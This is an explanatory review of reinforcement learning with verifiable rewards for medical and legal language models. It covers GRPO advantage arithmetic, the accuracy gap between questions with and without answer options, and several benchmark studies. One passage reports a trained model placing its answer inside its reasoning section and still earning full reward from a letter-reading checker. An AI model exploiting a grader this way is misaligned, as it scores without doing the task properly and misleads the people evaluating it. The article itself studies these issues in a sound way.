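# From exam questions to open-ended clinical and legal work: what reinforcement learning on checkable answers transfers

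## Exam items, open-ended tasks and how transfer is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. To make such a model good at medicine or law, developers usually take a general model and train it further, often partly on questions from licensing and course exams. An exam item is a question with a fixed answer key, usually multiple choice, so a short program can mark the answers without developers paying a doctor or a lawyer to read them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training that uses such checks. The model writes several answers, a program marks them, and the algorithm makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

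Doctors and lawyers gather facts, consider several possible explanations, and write for people who will act on what they read. They spend little of the working day choosing among four options, as they would in a multiple-choice exam. Whether higher exam scores lead to better performance at clinical and legal work is an empirical question.

### One patient, four tasks

Take an invented patient, written up as an exam item:

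> A 34-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with six hours of sharp chest pain, worse on breathing in, and shortness of breath. Two days ago she flew home from a holiday, a flight of eleven hours. She takes a combined contraceptive pill. Her pulse is 112 per minute, her respiratory rate 24 and her oxygen saturation 91%. Her right calf is swollen and tender. A chest X-ray is normal. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Pneumothorax (B) Pneumonia (C) Pulmonary embolism (D) Acute pericarditis

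The correct answer is C, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The facts follow the order that Tufts University (2016) prescribes to its question writers: presenting problem, history, physical findings, test results. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient and left out irrelevant details. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) lists two assumptions behind items like this one: someone has already identified the candidate answers, and the information is enough to choose among them. A real patient's record may not contain enough information to decide.

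Removing the four options from a multiple-choice item and asking "What is the most likely diagnosis?" turns it into a free-response question. The facts stay the same, but the model now has to write the answer itself. Well-made items still work without options, and Tufts University tells item writers to check this by covering the options and seeing whether an examinee could still answer. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on the same medical questions with and without options, but had to leave one test set out of the no-options condition because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. Free-text answers are also harder to mark. "Pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings of characters will reject two of them. Researchers therefore use a second language model, called a judge model, to compare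 each answer with the key, and any mistakes it makes affect the score.

The same woman might never reach an emergency department. She might type this into a chatbot:

> Sharp pain in my side since this morning, mostly when I breathe in. Got back from holiday on Sunday and probably pulled something lifting the suitcase. Is ibuprofen ok?

She gives no pulse or oxygen reading, doesn't mention her calf or the pill, and offers a wrong explanation of her own. "Pulmonary embolism" would be a poor reply. A good one would send her to an emergency department, explain why in plain words, and ask whether she is breathless or has a swollen leg. Many different texts could do that, so this is an open-ended task, one with no single keyed answer. Graders mark replies against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for this one prompt. The rubric would add points for urging emergency care and asking about the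 leg, and subtract points for recommending ibuprofen and rest. HealthBench, the best-known collection of this kind, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

In a simulated consultation, a patient played by an actor or another language model says "My chest hurts" and mentions her calf only if the doctor asks about her legs. *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, which describes a simulated Malay-speaking patient for medical students, calls this "progressive disclosure". A model can fail here by never asking, a failure that the exam item rules out. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* turned neurosurgical board questions into conversations and found that diagnostic accuracy dropped, which it attributes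 to the work of gathering information.

### A land sale as a bar question and as a memo

Law has the same split. Here is an invented problem in the form of a question from the bar examination, which US lawyers take before they may practise:

> A farmer agreed orally to sell a field to her neighbor for 60,000 dollars. The neighbor paid 20,000, took possession, fenced the field and built a barn on it. The farmer then refused to sign a deed. If the neighbor sues to compel the sale, who will probably win? (A) The farmer, because a contract for the sale of land must be in writing. (B) The farmer, because money would compensate the neighbor adequately. (C) The neighbor, because his part performance makes the oral contract enforceable. (D) The neighbor, because part payment alone makes an oral land contract enforceable.

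The key is C: American courts commonly enforce an oral sale of land once the buyer has paid, moved in and improved the property.

Suppose the neighbor now goes to a law office, and a partner wants a memo on whether to sue. The file contains a bank transfer marked "field", text messages that never mention a price, and a letter in which the farmer's lawyer calls the 20,000 dollars advance rent. The library has the state's statute and two appellate decisions that disagree about how much building is enough. Two good memos could reach different recommendations, but the writer has to notice that the rent theory is the main threat to the claim, work out which decision binds the local court, identify the missing evidence, and state how confident they are.

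The NextGen UBE, a new American bar exam, combines multiple-choice questions with open-ended writing. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) scheduled its first sitting for 28 and 29 July 2026 (NCBE, *Preparing for the NextGen UBE*). About 40% of the time goes to standalone multiple-choice questions (NCBE, *NextGen UBE Sample Questions*) and about a third to performance tasks. A standard performance task supplies a client file and a library and asks for one long piece of writing. Examinees are expected to spend 1.8 minutes on a standalone multiple-choice question and 60 minutes on a performance task (NCBE, *NextGen UBE Blueprint*, 2025). Of the two, only the multiple-choice questions come with a key that lets a training program check answers automatically.

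### What the reward loop does with an exam item

The most common way of running RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, with some randomness, so that they differ. A program extracts the final answer from each and assigns a reward. The algorithm then compares every answer with the others in its group by computing an advantage:

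$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Subtracting the mean gives an answer a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's average, so the model's answers to an easy question cannot all earn credit. This average replaces the second network that older methods trained to estimate the expected reward. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one step, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same method for the simplest case, in which the checker returns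 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

*InfiMed2* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models that read medical images as well as text. The team applied RLVR to the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, using a pool of 21,529 questions, 2,000 of them text-only items in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model writes eight answers per question, and the reward combines format compliance and answer accuracy in the ratio 1 to 9. The paper does not name its update rule, so the arithmetic below assumes the standard group-relative one. It also assumes that the required format is the one in the paper's test prompts, where the model must put the letter of its chosen option between answer tags.

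Suppose the question is the woman with chest pain. All eight answers end in a properly tagged letter, six of them C and two A. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the reward is 0.1 for format plus 0.9 for the right letter, so six answers earn 1.0 and two earn 0.1. The mean is 0.775 and the standard deviation 0.390. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.225/0.390, or about +0.58, and each wrong one −0.675/0.390, or about −1.73. (These figures divide by eight inside the standard deviation. Dividing by seven gives +0.54 and −1.62, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

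When all the answers are well formed, the 1-to-9 weighting has no effect, because the subtraction removes the format point that every answer receives and the division then removes the 0.9. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) expresses the resulting advantage in terms of the fraction *q* of correct answers, the only quantity it still depends on. The advantage is √((1−*q*)/*q*) for a correct answer and −√(*q*/(1−*q*)) for a wrong one. A single correct answer in eight therefore gets +2.65, while an item with eight correct answers has no effect because there is nothing to compare. The total push on the model is largest when half the answers are right, which fits the choice by Zhu and colleagues to favour questions with three to five correct answers in eight and use fewer of those that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

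The advantages change if one answer omits the letter. Six answers are still a tagged C and one is a tagged A, but the eighth reads "This is a pulmonary embolism; she needs a CT scan of the lung arteries now." If the program finds no letter to extract, that answer gets no reward for format or accuracy. The advantages become +0.58 for each of the six, −1.61 for the wrong diagnosis in the right format, and −1.85 for the right diagnosis in the wrong format. The update discourages the eighth answer most, although a colleague on the ward would have found it the most useful.

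A more forgiving program might recover the letter from an untidy answer and deduct only the format point, but standardisation turns this small deduction into a large penalty. If all eight answers are correct and one is badly formatted, seven receive a reward of 1.0 and one receives 0.9. The standard deviation is so small that the untidy answer's standardised reward is −2.65. On items that the model already solves, format is the only thing left to learn, and the algorithm applies the format penalty at full strength whatever its nominal weight.

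The rule also gives the whole answer, including the reasoning, a single score. Zhu and colleagues report a case where their model, before reinforcement learning, chose the correct option on a question about drug-induced anaemia but gave the wrong mechanism, attributing the anaemia to vitamin B12. An option check would give that answer full marks, and training on that score would make the mistaken explanation more likely as well as the correct option.

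A model trained in this loop may therefore score higher on exam items because it diagnoses better, because it more reliably ends with an answer letter the grader can read, or because it has become better at choosing an answer by comparing the options. The exam score alone cannot distinguish these causes.

### The format gap, transfer, and the table that holds both

Two quantities help to separate them. The format gap is one model's accuracy with options minus its accuracy on the same questions without them. Transfer is the change in performance on an untrained format or task, from the base model (the model as it was before the training in question) to the trained one. Fresh exam items of the same type do not count as transfer in this sense, since the format is the one the model practised. For a model trained on multiple-choice items, the scores go into four cells:

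| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained format (options shown) | *a* | *c* | *c* − *a*, the trained gain |
| Untrained format (no options) | *b* | *d* | *d* − *b*, the transfer |
| Format gap | *a* − *b* | *c* − *d* | |

The format gap is the difference between two scores in the same column, and transfer is the difference between two scores in the same row. The change in the gap equals the gain on the trained format minus the transfer. If training adds 20 points with options and 8 without, the gap widens by 12 points even though the model has improved at both, so a widening gap does not prove that training did harm.

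For an open-ended task, the bottom row holds rubric scores or ratings instead of accuracy. These use a different scale from exam accuracy, so subtracting a rubric score of 40% from an exam score of 80% does not give a meaningful format gap. Transfer can still be measured because it compares scores on the same scale.

The measured gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on which model is used as the baseline. The 4-billion-parameter InfiMed2 averages 66.73% over five medical image tests, 6.54 points above the general model Qwen3.5-4B. But that difference also includes the effects of further pretraining on medical text and images, followed by supervised training on written answers. Just before RLVR, InfiMed2 averaged 64.80%, so RLVR added 1.93 points. All five tests score only the option letter, so these results cover only multiple-choice questions, and Zhu and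 colleagues name open-ended clinical communication as future work.

Many studies report only the finished model's accuracy with and without answer options, which isn't enough to tell whether gains from training transferred. For example, a finished model might score 80% with options and 55% without. If the base model scored 60% and 35%, training added 20 points in both formats. If the base model scored 60% and 55%, none of the multiple-choice gain transferred to free response. If it scored 60% and 65%, training lowered free-response accuracy by 10 points.

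Even a model never trained on exams would score higher with answer options than without them. If it knows the answer to a fraction *k* of four-option items and guesses blindly at the rest, it will score *k* + (1−*k*)/4 with options and about *k* without, a gap of 10 points when *k* is 0.6. Options also give away the answer when careless question writers repeat a word from the case in the correct option, or write the wrong options as variations on the right one, so that the right one has the most in common with the others.

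*ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models, some general and some medical, on diagnostic questions with and without answer options, and all seven did worse without them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found the same pattern on questions about the news, where medical training can hardly be the cause. Average gaps ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 21 for GPT-4o mini. *ClinEdge* (2026), a collection of difficult real cases, found the opposite when seven models faced six cases in both formats. They passed 8 of 42 attempts with options and 12 of 42 without. Sixteen verdicts changed with the format, ten in favour of free response and six against, but in so small a sample that split could easily be due to chance.

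A comparison of finished models cannot show what training changed unless it includes the models they were trained from. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that the two largest drops among their fourteen models belong to the two medically specialised ones. Medical training may have made those models dependent on answer options, but the drop could also be older than that training. The fourteen do not include the general models from which the specialised ones came, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

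*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) tested a base model and several medical models trained from it, including AlphaMed, in more than one answer format. The base model had a negative gap, scoring much higher on short free-text answers than on multiple choice. Adding an instruction to reason step by step more than doubled its multiple-choice score but barely changed its free-response score. A gain from training measured against the plain prompt would therefore include much that rewording the prompt could have produced without training. The free-response questions also came from a language model that rewrote only the items it judged convertible. Unless both formats cover the same items, a difference between the two scores reflects the change of questions as well as the change of format.

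## The same medical questions with and without answer options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models with and without answer options on 2,576 questions: 1,273 from the US medical licensing exam (MedQA-USMLE), 1,000 from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and 303 from a bank of exam-preparation cases (MedBullets). Across the twelve models in their main comparison, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost more than 23 percentage points. The drop was largest on MedMCQA, where most questions test recall of a single fact (76.3% to 40.7%), but accuracy also fell on the patient cases in MedQA-USMLE (88.0% to 59.3%).

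The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most. Both are versions of Google's general Gemma 3 models. Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret these losses as a sign that medical training makes models rely more on the answer choices. That would mean medical training has mostly taught these models to pick from lists, so other possible explanations are worth checking. The last three columns below are calculated from the accuracies and token totals in their paper.

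| Model | With options (%) | Without (%) | Gap (points) | Gap after guessing correction | Tokens per question, with options | Tokens per question, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 20.5 | 1,620 | 490 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 1,890 | 900 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 1,680 | 400 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 25.4 | 2,620 | 1,950 |
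| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 25.2 | 1,890 | 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 25.9 | 1,950 | 1,270 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5 | 53.4 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 1,820 | 570 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6 | 41.2 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 1,870 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 20.3 | 1,690 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 31.2 | 5,730 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 33.0 | 1,620 | 180 |
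| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 1,810 | 210 |

### How much blind guessing explains

Turning round the earlier formula for blind guessing among four options gives the fraction *k* of answers that a model knows from its accuracy *p* with options:

$$k = \frac{4p - 1}{3}$$

For the mean accuracy of 82.3%, *k* is 76.4%. Blind guessing therefore accounts for about 6 of the 31 points, and about 25 remain.

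The correction matters more for comparing models, because a weak model guesses more often. Llama 3.1 8B has an above-average gap of 32.6 points, but random guessing would account for 12 of them, and its corrected gap is among the smallest in the table. The MedGemma models still have the largest corrected gaps, at about 33 points, followed by Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model, at 31.

Blind guessing is a crude model of how a test-taker handles a hard question, since one who can narrow the options to two and guess between them will be right half the time. Even that would not explain the models' scores. If they still got right every question they could answer without options, they must have answered 64% of the others correctly once the options appeared (31.4 of the remaining 49.1 percentage points), and if they got any of those wrong, the share must have been higher. Either the options gave the models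 something they could use, or the test without options failed to credit things they knew.

### Questions that need their options, and strict marking

Some exam questions can't be answered as intended without their options. One MedMCQA question reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and many statements about that tooth are true, so nobody could tell which one the examiner wanted. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from all 2,576 questions without first excluding such cases, and they don't report how many there were.

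*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many questions become unusable without their options. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues made some Polish professional exam questions open-ended, using text patterns to select those that can stand without options. Six medical experts who marked models' answers still threw out 167 of 1,200 samples, about 14%, because the question was unclear or invalid. Some of these questions were merely outdated, so the conversion did not cause every problem. If 14% of the questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's set were impossible to answer without options, and the models would otherwise have scored their usual 82% on them, this alone would produce a gap of 11 or 12 points. The true share could be lower, or it could be higher because Nananukul and Kejriwal did no filtering.

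It can't be the whole explanation, though. MedQA-USMLE questions mostly describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, which is reasonable to ask without answer options. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model without options, still fell from 94.7% with options to 76.5% without them on these questions.

The other possible explanation is faulty marking. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, saw the question, the text of the correct option and the model's answer. In the easy cases, it accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. For the rest, Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 verdicts, half acceptances and half rejections. The reviewer agreed with 49 and called one acceptance borderline.

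Only wrongful rejections would inflate the gap. The reviewer found none among 25 rejections, so the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 11%. Because the judge rejected roughly half of all answers, wrongful rejections probably add at most five or six points to the gap. However, the reviewer saw the judge's verdict and reason before giving an opinion, and a plausible reason may have led the reviewer to accept a wrongful rejection.

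There is also a kind of unfairness that this check would miss, because it comes from the key. When a question loses its options it may acquire a second sensible reading. A senior physician working with Lasik and colleagues went through 74 answers on which a medical expert had disagreed with seven AI judges. Where an answer addressed a valid reading of the question other than the one behind the key, the experts tended to accept it and the AI judges usually rejected it. A judge can apply the key perfectly and still mark down a good answer in this way. (Judges have other faults, which affect all free-text grading and come up later with rubrics.)

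### Shorter answers without options

Another problem is that the models used different numbers of tokens in the two settings, as the table shows. MedGemma 27B used about 1,620 tokens per question with options and about 180 without. Nananukul and Kejriwal also describe their prompt as identical across models and conditions, but their supplement lists a separate prompt for each setting.

These totals include the prompt. The average question is 82 words, so 180 tokens leave room for the question, an instruction and a brief answer, but hardly any reasoning. It is less clear how much of the 1,620 tokens is reasoning. The paper's cost comparison puts the no-options runs on "an equal-prompt basis", which suggests that the multiple-choice prompts were longer, and one in six questions counted in the multiple-choice total comes with a research abstract.

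MedGemma 27B's bills came to about $4.03 per million tokens with options and $3.35 without. Providers normally charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. If this one did, written text made up a larger share of the tokens with options, and because the total was also larger, MedGemma 27B must have written at least nine times as much per question when it could see the options.

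Without answer options, MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B cut their token use by a factor of almost nine or more, while no other model cut its use by more than a factor of 4.4. These three also had the largest gaps, before and after the guessing correction. Qwen 3.5 9B is not a medical model, but it ran in a "thinking" mode on the multiple-choice questions, writing out long chains of reasoning before it answered. Its use fell from 5,730 tokens to 530 when the options were removed. So "the models that stopped reasoning lost the most" fits the data at least as well as "the medical models lost the most". Separating the two explanations would require running MedGemma with equal reasoning in both formats, and the paper doesn't include that test.

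The supplement offers one clue to how much reasoning helps. Turning off thinking mode in Qwen 3.5 9B lowered its multiple-choice score by 2.9 points, which is small compared with a gap of 36.8 points. Reasoning could easily help more without options, when the model has to come up with candidate answers as well as choose among them, but this is an untested guess. Differences in how much models reason with and without options are a poor explanation of the average gap, because Qwen 3.7 Plus used three quarters as many tokens without options and still lost 28.9 points.

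The claim about medical models has other weaknesses. On the MedBullets cases, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, the average for all twelve models. The ranking also depends on whether the loss is measured in points or in odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Removing the options cut the odds by a factor of 6.6 for MedGemma 27B, 5.9 for MedGemma 4B, and 5.6 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, whose gap in points looks ordinary.

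Lasik and colleagues tested MedGemma 27B alongside Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size. In one multiple-choice experiment, they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct", so a model that picked the most plausible of the remaining answers would be wrong. On questions from the exam that Polish medical graduates take, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 10.2% for MedGemma 27B and from 74.5% to 9.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Both could give only an answer letter, so neither had an advantage in reasoning. The drops were nearly equal, which suggests that medical training did not make MedGemma unusually dependent on seeing the right answer.

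Both scores are below the 20% expected from random choice among five options, so the models were biased against "none". This may partly be a learned habit, since such an option is rarely correct in real exams. Models can also be biased towards "none". MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the same altered questions, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to overfitting towards that option rather than to medical knowledge. Such biases affect the comparison between MedGemma and Gemma less because the two models behave so similarly, but the comparison still covers only one way of removing the correct answer from the options.

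### What a list of options gives away

Models might do well with options because their training data included these exact questions and options. The exams are public, and many websites copy them. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the missing question. The judge then decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. The larger MedGemma model succeeded on 17.9% and the smaller on 15.5%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 9.3%.

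They present the success rate as a proxy for memorisation, but their own control experiments suggest that it is more a measure of how much a list of options reveals about the question. For example, anyone with medical training who sees a collapsed lung, pneumonia, a lung clot and an inflamed heart lining as the options can tell that the question is about chest pain and breathlessness, and has a fair idea of which details will decide the answer. In one control, two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In another, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to finish the text. Telling them which dataset the question came from made almost no difference to how closely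 they matched the real second half (a similarity score of 22.4 against 22.3).

Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, scoring 88.4% against 81.0% with answer options and 62.9% against 48.4% without. In both formats, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high for these questions. The gap in percentage points nearly doubles without options, from 7.4 to 14.5, but this is because most models score near the maximum with options, not because they rely more on memory without them. The advantage disappears when the analysis compares different models on the same question, as one would expect if some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

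Without answer options, models lost about 25 points on the questions they could reconstruct and about 33 on the ones they could not, so familiarity with the questions does not explain the format gap.

The answer options can still cause problems. Lasik and colleagues note that models sometimes choose correctly when key parts of the question are missing, citing *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education* (Singh et al., 2025), among others. That paper introduced the paired question set FreeMedQA.

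### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Guessing, broken questions, strict marking and shorter reasoning could each explain part of the 31-point gap, and their effects overlap. The rest is probably the difference between recall (producing an answer from the question alone) and recognition (identifying it in a list). A model gets the same reward for the correct letter whether it recalls the answer or recognizes it, so training on exam items doesn't specifically encourage better recall.

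If this account is right, the gap should be small for knowledge that a model has met thousands of times and large for knowledge it has barely met. Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, has the data to check. He wrote and collected 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), some on the physics found in every textbook and others on the operation of scanners made by one manufacturer, GE. Four models answered them with and without options. (Accuracy in percent, with options → without.)

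| Topic | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue relaxation and image contrast | 100.0 → 95.5 | 100.0 → 95.5 | 97.0 → 92.5 | 98.5 → 76.1 |
| Pulse sequences | 98.2 → 78.2 | 97.3 → 82.4 | 97.9 → 80.0 | 94.5 → 54.8 |
| Safety | 98.6 → 69.0 | 99.3 → 67.6 | 97.9 → 66.2 | 98.6 → 34.5 |
| GE scanner operations | 94.6 → 29.8 | 92.6 → 26.6 | 90.1 → 26.1 | 88.7 → 13.8 |
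| All questions | 97.1 → 60.3 | 96.6 → 61.1 | 95.2 → 58.4 | 93.2 → 37.1 |

When the answer options are removed, the three stronger models lose less than five points on relaxation and contrast, the core physics of MRI, but about 65 points on GE scanner operations. This drop is almost impossible to predict from the multiple-choice scores. GPT-5.4 scores 94.6% on the scanner questions with options, and it must get at least 92% of the questions it can't answer unaided right when it sees the options. The safety results are arguably more worrying. Llama 3.3 70B scores about as well as GPT-5.4 with options, at 98.6%, but answers barely a third of the questions correctly without them.

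Shorter reasoning cannot be the cause here, because even with options the models gave no reasoning and replied with a single letter, using about five tokens. Strict marking explains only a small part of it. In a human check of 136 answers, the judge model, a version of Grok, disagreed with the human on 14, and in 13 of those it had rejected an answer that the human accepted. Radau estimates that the true scores are only 2 to 3 points higher.

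The length of the correct options is a more serious problem for the comparison. In 84.9% of the multiple-choice items, the correct option is more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one. Question writers tend to make correct options longer because correct statements need qualifications, and a model can use length to pick the answer without knowing anything about scanners. On the harder items, all five models that took the multiple-choice test scored 8 to 20 points higher when the correct option was conspicuously long. Part of that 92% therefore reflects option length rather than recognition of the correct answer. The differences between topics are harder to dismiss, because the same model's scores still range from 95.5% to 29.8% without options, when length can't help.

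Radau also tested a format between the two. He left out the options but added a plausible wrong answer to each question, said he thought it was correct and asked whether the model agreed, partly to test whether models would give in to a mistaken user. Every model did better overall than with the bare question: GPT-5.4 rose from 60.3% to 67.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 37.1% to 39.6%. The wrong answer shows what kind of answer is expected, such as a number, a setting or the name of a technique, and removes one tempting candidate, but it doesn't give models the right answer to recognise. So at least part of what they lose without options is information about what the examiner wants. One of Sonnet's mistakes looks like an example of this. Asked about GE's version of a method for speeding up scans, it answered GRAPPA, the better-known name across manufacturers, but the answer key had ARC.

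The gap between scores with and without answer options partly reflects a real weakness in recall, which matters in clinical work because patients don't supply a list of possible answers. It also reflects uncertainty about which answer the examiner had in mind, which arises when the options are removed from a question written to include them. Doctors don't face this second problem with patients.

### When free text does better

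All the questions so far have answers that a model might fail to retrieve, but in triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, everybody knows the possible answers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 60 written cases. In one condition, the model had to choose one of four lettered options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department. In the other, it replied freely, and two judge models decided which of the four options its advice matched. The patient descriptions were byte-for-byte identical in both conditions.

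When cases were written the way patients talk, answering in free text instead of choosing from options raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 percentage points, or ten cases out of 60. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B by 10.0 points and of Qwen3-8B by 6.7. The two Gemma results are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031 for each), but the Qwen result easily could be. When cases were written in a structured clinical style, the differences went in the same directions but were smaller and not statistically significant. In most of the cases behind these differences, the two formats led to neighbouring levels of urgency.

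The direction of the effect isn't consistent across larger models either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they ran an emergency asthma case 25 times per condition. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised the emergency every time in free text, but in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter. Two Claude models showed no such drop.

Because the small models are open, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could also train simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity while it processed the patient's story, whether the case was an emergency. The classifiers were almost perfect in both formats, scoring 0.95 to 1.00 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same information was harder to read out just before the model produced its letter. This suggests that the models encoded the urgency equally well in both formats, and that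 the format interfered when they turned it into an answer. The evidence is tentative, with only 60 cases and three models, and the researchers leave open that the formats also change something in the models that they did not measure.

Scoring was also difficult because some of the free replies from Gemma 3 12B did not commit to one level of urgency. One type of reply told the patient to go to an emergency department if their blood pressure was above 180/120, to a clinic the same day if the upper reading was between 140 and 180, and to a doctor within two weeks otherwise. The judges had to convert this into one of the four levels and mark it right or wrong, even though the case did not include the patient's blood pressure and asking them to check it may have been the best advice.

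## Free-response accuracy before and after training on exam items

In 2025, two teams each trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on exam items. Both teams tested the model with and without answer options, before and after training.

### Rewarding the option letter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards first succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a model can give almost any answer and lucky guesses are rare. *Med-RLVR* (2025) points out that multiple-choice questions have far fewer possible answers, so the benefits might not carry over to them. With four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, which makes a correct answer weak evidence of good reasoning.

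*Med-RLVR* used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The model was rewarded for picking the right option on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. It matched a model given supervised training on the same questions on MedQA, and scored 8 points higher on the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. Those questions are also multiple-choice, so the 8-point gain is not evidence of transfer to open-ended work.

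At first the model failed to follow the required output format. Later, for a time, it gave the answer in the part of its output meant for thinking. A program that reads only the final letter gives such a response full marks.

*Beyond Distillation*, the paper that introduced AlphaMed, presents it as the first medical model to show that reasoning can emerge from reinforcement learning alone. Its developers trained it on public multiple-choice questions, marked its answers with simple rules, and gave it no worked solutions from a stronger model to imitate. If AlphaMed learned to reason about medicine, that reasoning should also help with questions that don't list possible answers.

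### One model, trained and tested in three formats

Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlphaMed's training questions, which come from MedQA and MedMCQA. They trained one version to choose an option. They trained others on the same questions rewritten without options, to give either a short answer or a list of possible answers ranked by likelihood. They then tested every version in all three formats on four exams: MedQA, MedMCQA, the health part of MMLU-Pro, and MedXpertQA.

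A judge model graded the short answers and lists. It accepted 43.2% of the untrained model's short answers, while 7.9% matched the answer key exactly.

The model trained on options earned half its reward for choosing the right letter and half for setting off its reasoning with the required tags. The first version of the study, from September 2025, gives these average accuracies in percent. The untrained model appears twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step.

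| | Before, plain prompt | Before, step-by-step prompt | After training on options | Change from plain | Change from step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options shown (trained format) | 13.4 | 31.2 | 39.3 | +25.9 | +8.1 |
| Short answers (untrained format) | 43.2 | 43.4 | 46.3 | +3.1 | +3.0 |
| Ranked lists (untrained format) | 40.0 | 48.5 | 40.1 | +0.1 | −8.5 |
| Format gap (options minus short answers) | −29.8 | −12.1 | −7.0 | | |

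The free-response test includes only the exam items that could be converted to open questions. The format gaps in the bottom row are therefore less reliable than the changes within each row, which compare the untrained and trained models on the same questions.

### How much of the gain is a readable answer

The base model's starting score of 13.4% is suspiciously low. Two of the four exams have up to ten options per question and the other two have four, so blind guessing would average about 17 or 18%. A model that knows some medicine should do better, and this one got 43% of the short answers right. Most likely, the marking program often couldn't find an option letter in its output. Taveekitworachai and colleagues give that explanation for the 17.8% score of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model built on the same base. Applying it to the base model is a well-supported inference.

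The score looks even stranger next to those of other models in the same family. With options, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 29.6% and the 14-billion one 35.9%, so the middle-sized model did far worse than the 3-billion one. On short answers, accuracy rose with model size as expected, from 35.7% to 43.2% to 45.3%.

Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025) also tested the untrained 7-billion-parameter model in *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*. It scored 59.6% on MedQA and 52.7% on the health part of MMLU-Pro. Even if it had scored zero on the other two exams, its average over the four would have been 28%, twice what Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured for the untrained model. An average of about 22% on those two exams would have matched their trained model's 39.3%. The two teams used different prompts and scoring code, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a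 difference this large is very unlikely to reflect medical knowledge.

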